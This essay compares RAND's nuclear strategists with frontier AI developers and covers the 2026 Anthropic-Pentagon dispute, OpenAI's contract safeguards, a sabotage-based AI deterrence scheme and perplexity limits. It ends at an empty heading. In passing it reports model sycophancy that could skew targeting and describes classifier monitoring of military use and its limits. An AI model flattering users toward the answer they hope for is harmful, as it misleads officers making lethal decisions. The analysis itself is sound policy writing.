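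Schelling, by contrast, needed no secrets for his work on stability, limited war or the hotline. Secrecy also limited the people who worked under it. The Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's physicists after 1950, and its security rules eventually isolated them from the rest of the organisation. Scientists who gave confidential advice on missile defence could not easily reply when officials misrepresented it, as *Advice and Dissent* recounts.

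RAND let its analysts publish a good deal, sometimes reluctantly. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* incorporated some RAND papers but was not an official RAND product. In the preface to a 1958 paper on shelters, Kahn implied that one of RAND's research managers was unhappy about its distribution outside the Air Force, and that a colleague thought the paper "undesirable". Publication helped the strategists influence Congress, the universities and Moscow, but it did little when the decision belonged to the Air Force, which built no shelters after *The Delicate Balance of Terror* had made Wohlstetter famous. Kaufmann's plan for sparing cities entered the war plan through a private briefing, and McNamara explained it to the public more than a year later.

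Having allies in office comes closest to being a necessary condition for the strategists' influence. Particular officials wanted nearly every clear change in the table. White wanted the recall rule, Wiesner and Kennedy wanted the locks, and McNamara wanted the war plan changed. Kistiakowsky had the same kind of advantage over Wohlstetter in 1958 because he had access to Eisenhower.

Even with support from senior officials, the strategists did not always get what they wanted. McNamara's analysts had a large say in how many missiles the Air Force bought, but when three of them proposed an outside review of SAC's war plan, the Air Force blocked it. In its official history of the defence secretary's office, the OSD Historical Office heads one part of its account of 1965 to 1968 "'Systems Analysis' Becomes a Fighting Term".

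The strategists' influence did not depend on their being right. Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reports that in June 1957 RAND warned the Air Force to expect a Soviet satellite around 17 September. When Sputnik went up on 4 October, Washington's response was, in Hounshell's word, "panicked". RAND's overestimates of Soviet missile strength did little harm to its reputation. In the first years of the Vietnam War, the Pentagon preferred Gouré's hopeful reading of the Viet Cong interviews to Kellen's accurate one.

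In a US Naval Institute review of a recent book on the arms controllers, which Matias cites, Commander Michael Axel argues that policymakers feel pressed to rely on experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons because governments rarely use them and so have little experience to go on. In Vietnam, events showed within months whether the forecasts were right.

### The Air Force tries to rein in RAND

RAND's contract described its work as providing the Air Force with "independent objective analyses". Wohlstetter quoted the phrase in a February 1960 memorandum to RAND's management committee on the problems of keeping up broad policy research. The phrase left open what would happen if the Air Force disliked an analysis, or if RAND wanted to work for somebody else.

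Both questions became pressing when McNamara took office. The Air Force had paid for most of RAND's expertise, and McNamara's staff, several of them from RAND, now used it to turn down the Air Force's requests for missiles. The Air Force wanted RAND to do less for the rest of the Defense Department. Congress was also pressing the Air Force to cut back on outside consultants. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (December 1961) called the use of organisations like RAND "a unique and justifiable solution". But Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, made a serious effort to bring RAND under tighter control.

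He failed. In April 1962 his deputy, Max Golden, met Franklin Collbohm, the former Douglas engineer who was RAND's president, to look for a compromise. Collbohm said the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or see it close immediately. After listening for more than an hour, Golden told him that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". He then accepted the old terms, in his words, "with a gun at our head". Hounshell's account relies on Golden's memorandum, which is in LeMay's papers, so it gives the losing side's version of the meeting.

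Collbohm could make such a threat because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND. The threat protected RAND as an institution, but it would have been a clumsy way to defend one analyst whose report had annoyed a general, and no RAND president could have used it often.

By then several of the strategists had left, most of them for the Pentagon, and Kahn had set up his own institute in 1961. The dispute may not have been why they left, since a job close to the secretary of defence was attractive in itself. But once they had gone, the Air Force had no contract it could use to restrain them.

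RAND's managers also kept a reserve fund. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, described it in Columbia University's oral history interviews as something like an endowment for work that did not interest the Air Force. He also recalled that by his time RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force, so that the Air Force knew what its money was for. Very senior officers occasionally met the board and sat in on briefings, according to another part of the Columbia interviews. This contact let RAND make its case to the Air Force's leaders, but it also gave the Air Force plenty of chances to discourage a study without forbidding it.

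The Air Force had not managed to keep RAND working only for it, and by 1964 RAND was interviewing Viet Cong prisoners for McNaughton's office. Collbohm's threat had preserved the contract that let RAND choose its own subjects. But neither the threat nor the contract required the Air Force to act on RAND's findings or gave RAND a right to classified information. After Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Defense Department was therefore able to put the Air Force in charge of RAND's classified documents.

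### What historians make of it

Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) did much to establish the view that a small group of civilians worked out how the United States would plan for nuclear war and then carried their ideas into office. Kaplan takes their power seriously, though he does not think they made such a war controllable. Alex Abella's later history of RAND, *Soldiers of Reason*, attributes even more influence to RAND. Bookforum's review of Abella's book calls RAND arguably the most influential nongovernmental policy organisation in American history, and says its people helped bring about the arms race, the Vietnam War and the Rolling Thunder bombing, among other things.

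The 1962 war plan is the best evidence for this view, since McNamara ordered a review so soon after Kaufmann's briefing. Vietnam is much weaker evidence, because officials used the theory selectively. Abella also observes that a 1982 Pentagon guidance paper, which called for American forces able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, repeated Kaufmann's argument of 1961. But officials facing the same problem twenty years apart could have reached the same answer independently, so the similarity proves little without evidence of how the idea passed from Kaufmann to the officials of 1982.

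Bruce Kuklick came to nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2006 book *Blind Oracles*. According to a summary in *Origins*, the Air Force of the 1950s generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a larger budget, and Eisenhower had no taste for abstract theory. Kennedy gave intellectuals jobs, but many of their theories served only to justify policy or, after Vietnam, to excuse it. McNamara, for example, later blamed the war on a lack of "social knowledge" that nobody could have supplied. Kuklick thinks defence intellectuals knew no more than earlier decision-makers did. He would still keep experts, since the alternative is to leave decisions to "habit, authority, or chance".

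Much of the record fits Kuklick's argument. Counterforce gave General White an answer to the Navy, and the second strike gave airmen a new reason to ask for bombers. McNamara changed his doctrine without changing the number of Minuteman missiles. But the rule that the Air Force backed ideas that would raise its budget is too simple, since it rejected Paxson's fleet and accepted a recall rule that cost very little.

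Assured destruction helped McNamara defend a number he had already chosen, but it also gave the budget director grounds to question buying any more.

Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) shares Kuklick's suspicion but emphasises a different motive. He calls the scientists who advised the government on arms control "R&D elites" and argues, as he told the Harvard Gazette, that their institutions' interests shaped what they said about stability. Matias highlights Wilson's phrase for the result, a "doctrine of development without deployment".

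Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), gives one example of how advice and research contributed to each other. In the 1960s, government consultants considered whether lasers could destroy ballistic missiles. Their calculations and experiments, done amid classified studies, founded a new field of physics, nonlinear optics. Wilson's evidence comes from private letters, government records and traces of the scientists' consulting income.

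Wilson also shows that early arms controllers disagreed about what "stability" meant. *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, Stanford University's outline of a talk he gave while writing the thesis, contrasts the strategists' static balance of deterrence with Wiesner's version. Wiesner, who had trained as a control engineer, wanted comprehensive agreements that would continually correct the arms race. The strategists' version, which left large arsenals in place, prevailed. This fits Wilson's argument, although Wiesner's version also required far more Soviet cooperation.

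Wilson argues that deterrence owed less to RAND than people suppose. An extract from the book traces the word to criminology and notes that Brodie did not use it in his 1946 essays. Senator Brien McMahon, who had led the Justice Department's criminal division, brought it into the nuclear debate in September 1951. Gordon Dean, who had assisted him there, used it in a book two years later. Dulles, another lawyer, compared aggressors to burglars, and Kaufmann wanted to "fit the punishment to the crime". Brodie had made the argument without using the word, so this history is better evidence about the vocabulary than about the idea. Still, lawyers in office were applying the concept to the bomb before most of the strategists had written about it.

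Reviewers have split sharply. Publishers Weekly welcomed "a sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology". In January 2026, Wilson published an article on Bethe and Garwin in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose *Hans Bethe* page lists four replies to it, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom and the historian Barton Bernstein.

Bernstein objects mainly to how Wilson reads documents. In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote of Nike-Zeus, an early missile defence, that there "may be valid arguments", but Wilson wrote that they said there were. Wilson also writes that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence that year, while Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a $63 million cut. Bernstein also asks why Wilson apparently never interviewed Garwin, who was available until 2024, and why the article seems so different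 from the 2014 thesis.

These complaints about the treatment of two men are serious, but they weaken the general argument less, because Wilson says that some scientists served the weapons institutions "without realizing they were doing it". That claim has to be judged by what the advice favoured, so showing that Bethe was sincere does not answer it.

Wilson's argument has mixed results by that test. The 1963 treaty let the laboratories keep testing underground, and the 1972 agreements did not limit accuracy or multiple warheads, both much as Wilson would expect. But disputes over inspection and the Soviet wish to catch up also help explain those gaps. Other cases fit his argument less well. RAND's analysts wanted the Air Force to protect its existing bombers instead of buying more. The moratorium that Schelling admired stopped the laboratories' test explosions altogether, and the ABM Treaty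 banned even the testing of interceptors in space. Wilson's argument works better for scientists with weapons contracts than for RAND's economists and political scientists, whose main customer, the Air Force, wanted aircraft more than research.

### What would count as proof

An analyst who proposed something before the government did it may have caused it, anticipated it or merely described it. Evidence can distinguish these possibilities only if it would be surprising without the analyst's influence.

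Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian starts out 50 per cent confident that RAND caused a given change. She learns that the Air Force brought its bombers home after RAND's briefings. This was 90 per cent likely if RAND was the cause, but still 70 per cent likely if the Air Force was only reacting to the growing Soviet stockpile, so her confidence rises only to 56 per cent. For the recall rule, she learns that the Air Force adopted the procedure RAND had described, under the same name. If this was 50 per cent likely with RAND's influence and 5 per cent likely without it, her confidence rises from 50 to 91 per cent. A distinctive detail that reappears in an official order is stronger evidence of influence than a general resemblance. A decision that went against the decision-maker's interests would be stronger still, but the record contains few such decisions.

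If Kaufmann had never briefed McNamara, the secretary would still have had the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's report, which argued against counterforce and made recommendations close to the policy he had reached by the end of 1963. RAND's analysts therefore probably changed the war plan, but they may only have delayed his move to assured destruction.

The United States would have had a second-strike force without the base study, because the Navy was developing Polaris, the hardest American weapon to destroy, for its own reasons. The Soviet Union also put missiles in silos and submarines, though it had no independent equivalent of RAND. The analysts could more plausibly have changed the timing, the cost and how vulnerable the bombers were in the meantime.

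Some documents could still shift these judgements. The papers of the Air Staff committee that analysed the base study in 1953 would be direct evidence of whether RAND changed officers' minds or confirmed what they already thought. Hounshell reported in 1997 that RAND's 1957 study of civil defence and the proceedings of a conference on protecting bases and missile sites were still secret. Abella had unusual access to RAND's archives, but not to top-secret material.

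On missile defence, the government has closed Bethe's papers, while most of Garwin's at the American Philosophical Society were substantially open by late 2024. Bernstein also wants historians to use the files of the *Scientific American* editors who worked on Bethe and Garwin's article. For the ABM Treaty, Soviet records of what officials thought of their scientists' meetings with Americans would matter more than any of these, because the least certain point in that case is whether the American theory influenced the Soviet decision to sign.

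## What frontier AI developers have done about military AI norms

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell their technology to the armed forces, whereas RAND's analysts advised the Air Force on weapons that other people built. The developers can therefore try to write rules for the technology's use into their contracts, and most of what they have done about military norms has taken this form. People in or near the industry have also proposed strategies and limits that resemble nuclear ones, and governments have made a few statements about AI and nuclear weapons.

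### Usage policies before 2026

For several years, frontier AI developers' policies on military work grew more permissive. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy, which lists things that customers agree not to do with its models.

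Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took on classified work early but kept two limits. The fullest account of its dealings with the Pentagon is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

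Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy's limits. A monitor in the version of Claude for national security customers scored the risk of requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

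Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence, and he objected to them only because today's models were too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability, and it might drop the second limit once the models improved.

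The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in how the country fights within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The Joint Chiefs had a similar fear in 1962, that a coded lock might leave an officer unable to fire. In March Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that doesn't want to judge military operations could still end up judging one if it alone can grant an exception.

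On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied Claude was essential.

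Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language, saying "I think we are very close here".

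### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The rulings reflect conflicting views, though each concerns a separate designation.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | An older defence procurement law | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
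| Result | Largely for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two to one |
| Main finding | The government was punishing criticism | The Pentagon had enough reason to see a risk |
| Effect | Blocked the wider ban and the boycott by contractors | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

Lin noted that the government had abandoned its first argument, that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found was based mainly on the company's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not punish Anthropic for its opinions.

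The appeals court reviewed much the same history and saw a contract disagreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Lin had described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial model, and had found no sign that the agency suspected malice. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work.

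The judges had shown their doubts at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that "the model is still unpredictable". Amodei had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. It is a fair reason for caution about any developer's model, so it does little to justify excluding only Anthropic's.

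Several groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its petition argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not yet announced a decision on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

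### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI (2026) said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Its three "red lines" were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

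The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight rules. OpenAI accepted the sort of wording that Anthropic rejected, but it kept some technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, where they might operate an autonomous weapon. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that detect prohibited uses.

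Anthropic had a firm prohibition but no way to check compliance, while OpenAI got softer wording and a way to check. OpenAI's arrangement is more likely to reveal a clear violation, but it is less useful when the two sides disagree about what the red lines mean, because surveillance that OpenAI finds objectionable may still be lawful. Keeping a model in the cloud controls where it runs, but an officer could still pass the model's list of targets to a drone. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He wrote the message within hours of losing the government's business to a rival, and later apologised for it.

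### What changed in military practice

Nothing in the public record shows that the Pentagon adopted either of Anthropic's limits as a rule. Hegseth's January order took contracts in the opposite direction. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive predates this dispute and does not ban such weapons.

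Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the limits had not held back the armed forces' use of its models. If he was right, the argument was about future uses and who would decide on them.

The most visible consequence was a change of supplier, but the change was incomplete. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A month later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began to use Mythos, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

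### A deterrence theory for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, was the most ambitious borrowing from nuclear strategy, and it came from outside the contract disputes. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang headed Scale AI at the time, which prepared training data for AI developers and had Pentagon contracts. He has since become head of AI at Meta.

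They were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built it first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop it. They could spy on the project, then covertly corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb the buildings. If each state expects this response, none gains by racing ahead. The three named the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already existed between the great powers.

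To make it more stable, they wanted governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections. The advice on location is close to Kaufmann's idea of sparing cities in a nuclear war. A state could attack a remote data centre without killing many people, which should make the threat of an attack easier to believe.

But the scheme reverses the logic of the second strike. Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted retaliatory forces to be hard to destroy so that neither side would gain by attacking first. Under this scheme, deterrence depends on data centres staying easy to destroy, so a government that buried or dispersed its computers would undermine it. Governments would also threaten to act before a rival succeeds, because retaliation might come too late.

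The main objection is that nobody knows what would justify sabotage. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a dangerous training run may look much like the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government rates a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a loss of 100, and sabotage, including the risk of war, as a loss of 20. If sabotage is sure to work, it looks worthwhile once the rival's project has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. The rival thinks the chance is 5 per cent and expects no attack, but the government, working from partial intelligence, estimates 30 per cent and attacks.

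Hendrycks and his co-authors paid particular attention to AI systems that carry out AI research themselves, because progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's control. Automated AI research is the best candidate for a clear threshold, but companies automate research one task at a time. No line between an AI that helps researchers and one that replaces them is as obvious as the river Schelling's commanders could settle on, which was the only one on their map. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly adopted the scheme.

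### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 relies on a number. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly it does, so a lower figure is better. If p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

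A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The quantity in the brackets is called the loss, and researchers often use loss and perplexity interchangeably.

OpenAI's chief scientist thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, acknowledging that this would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Developers could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than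 people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for such limits, with safeguards before each step.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed on the need to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but wrote that loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for things like solving science problems and writing working code.

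Suppose, to use invented figures, that a limit bars companies from pretraining a model to a perplexity below 4. One company stops pretraining at 4.1 and spends all its remaining computing power on reinforcement learning. Another reaches 3.9 and does little more. Only the second has broken the limit, though the first may have the more capable model. A limit on loss alone would thus encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it does not measure. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers similarly left warheads unlimited, and both superpowers added more of them.

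A perplexity limit would also be harder to verify than the nuclear test moratorium that Schelling admired. Other countries could usually detect a large nuclear test, but only the developer sees its model's loss, and the figure depends on which text the developer uses to measure it. Someone would have to set a standard test and check the results. By early December the two companies had exchanged data but had not agreed on a limit.

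These proposals concern AI development in general and would not restrict weapons. A model well below any likely limit could still help guide a drone or choose targets, and a company could comply with the limit while supplying the Pentagon on any terms it liked.

### What governments have agreed

The clearest statement between governments came on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

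The statement has no definitions and no means of checking compliance. Under it, an officer or president could make the final decision while relying on an AI system for everything he knows about the attack. American policy was already stricter in this respect. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

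Trump and Xi discussed some of the same issues in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which dealt specifically with nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that it found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Without a text, neither government can easily hold the other to such a commitment.

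AI developers have no documented role in either case. The nearest thing to one is a pair of meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, where people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere discussed AI risks with Chinese experts. Officials in Washington and Beijing knew about the meetings, which the *Financial Times* revealed in January 2024. The format resembled the scientists' meetings on missile defence in the 1960s. But no public evidence connects the Geneva discussions to the Lima statement, and the United States had adopted its own rule on nuclear decisions a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

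## Whether the RAND example fits frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers now work so closely with the American armed forces that they could be called "embedded", as could RAND's analysts in the 1950s. But the word covers three different positions. A company can sell the armed forces the system itself, as Douglas sold aircraft. An adviser can be paid by the armed forces for analysis and have no product to sell, as RAND was after 1948. Or a person can leave for a government post and help make the decisions, as Enthoven and Rowen did in 1961. If their advice is unwelcome, the company may lose sales, the adviser may lose a contract for studies, and the official may lose an argument or, at worst, his job.

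The developers are mainly sellers, though their contracts also make them advisers. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to draw on their "technology and talent" (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. All four contracts provide for the companies to receive briefings on missions and threats and to advise the Pentagon on its plans for AI. An OpenAI contract dated 27 February 2026 also allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

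The same company can therefore advise the Pentagon on what AI it needs and then sell it that AI. Douglas was in this position until 1948, when RAND became independent.

### Interests, secrets, publication and allies

In the nuclear cases, the analysts' influence depended on whether an idea suited the sponsor and whether they had access to secrets, could publish, and had allies in office.

The Pentagon and the rest of the national security establishment want what the developers make. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that the president told the FBI and the office that coordinates American intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with these companies. That gets the developers a hearing, but the Air Force also welcomed RAND and still took only the advice that gave commanders more freedom. If the Pentagon behaves similarly,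 it will probably welcome safeguards that make a model more reliable and resist those that make it refuse instructions.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that fits this prediction, with contract language calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then said it was not the final version. Even if the document was only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon asked for, and OpenAI's account suggests that a developer can sometimes refuse and keep the contract.

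The developers have uneven access to secrets. They know more about their models than the Pentagon does, and they receive briefings, but they may not learn what the armed forces do with the models. Biddle cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. RAND's analysts knew much more about the subject of their advice. Wohlstetter's team, for example, could check its conclusions against the Air Force's plan for where the bombers would go.

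Developers can also lose officials' trust by asking questions. According to the appeals court's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, cited the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

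Developers can publish freely about their models, and Anthropic took its argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons to the public. But most of the agreements are hidden. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that Congress had not seen the terms that eight technology companies accepted that May for work on classified networks. The Pentagon had disclosed little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". In the OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and the companies were also working on safety measures in secret that summer, while the companies proposed ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts.

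RAND's publications sometimes irritated the Air Force, which kept funding it anyway. It is disputed whether an AI developer can criticise the Pentagon as safely, because the two courts that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for its speech. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, which they said would "threaten all defense contractors".

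The developers' greatest weakness is a shortage of allies in government. A particular official backed nearly every clear change in the nuclear cases, but no senior Pentagon official has publicly taken up a limit proposed by a developer. A few people have moved from the industry into government. Paul Christiano, who once led an alignment team at OpenAI, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but the institute was part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Neither job resembles Enthoven's, which included drafting the secretary of defence's memorandum on nuclear forces.

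Congress may be a better place to look. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The proposal would give officials more information about models in use, but the companies and the Pentagon could ignore the guidance.

### The case for the comparison

Employees of frontier AI developers know things about AI that the government needs and cannot easily learn elsewhere. RAND's economists could study a bomber base without having built a bomber, because speed, range and blast damage were known. A language model's failures are harder to predict, and the people who trained it have seen the most of them.

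In *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger bases her case for partnership on this gap. Her example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answers to please the user. An officer who asks whether a building is an enemy headquarters, and plainly hopes that it is, may get a yes that a neutral question would not have produced. Developers know little about classified threats or about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain.

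Military ideas about AI are also unsettled, as ideas about nuclear weapons were when Schelling began writing about stability. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that in December its organisers were still issuing instructions for setting it up. A new command needs definitions and procedures, and the first workable ones may last a long time.

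Developers have one advantage over RAND because they can build safeguards into their own product. Iklé could only recommend a lock for nuclear weapons, and engineers at Sandia had to make it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run software that detects them, or keep the model off machines that could be used in battle.

Neuberger thinks Anthropic "overreached" by asking for restrictions beyond the law, because only the government answers for the country's safety. She thinks that if the company found the law on surveillance inadequate, it should have explained the problem to Congress and argued for a better one. She also wants the Pentagon to make permanent the "listening tour" it held after Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, the drone-footage contract.

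That tour is the best precedent for her view. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, consulted engineers, officers and critics before proposing principles for military AI. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. One requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much like some of RAND's ideas, the principles passed from outside advisers to a department that wanted them. But they were general enough for nearly everyone to accept, and they did not settle whether a supplier could forbid a lawful use.

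Neuberger partly recognises a difficulty with her argument. She writes that lawmaking always trails technology and that asking whether an action is lawful is never enough. A developer that follows her advice may therefore know about a danger years before Congress acts, and in the meantime can only advise a customer who is free to ignore it. RAND was often in that position, but it did not also have to decide whether to supply the bombs.

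### The case against it

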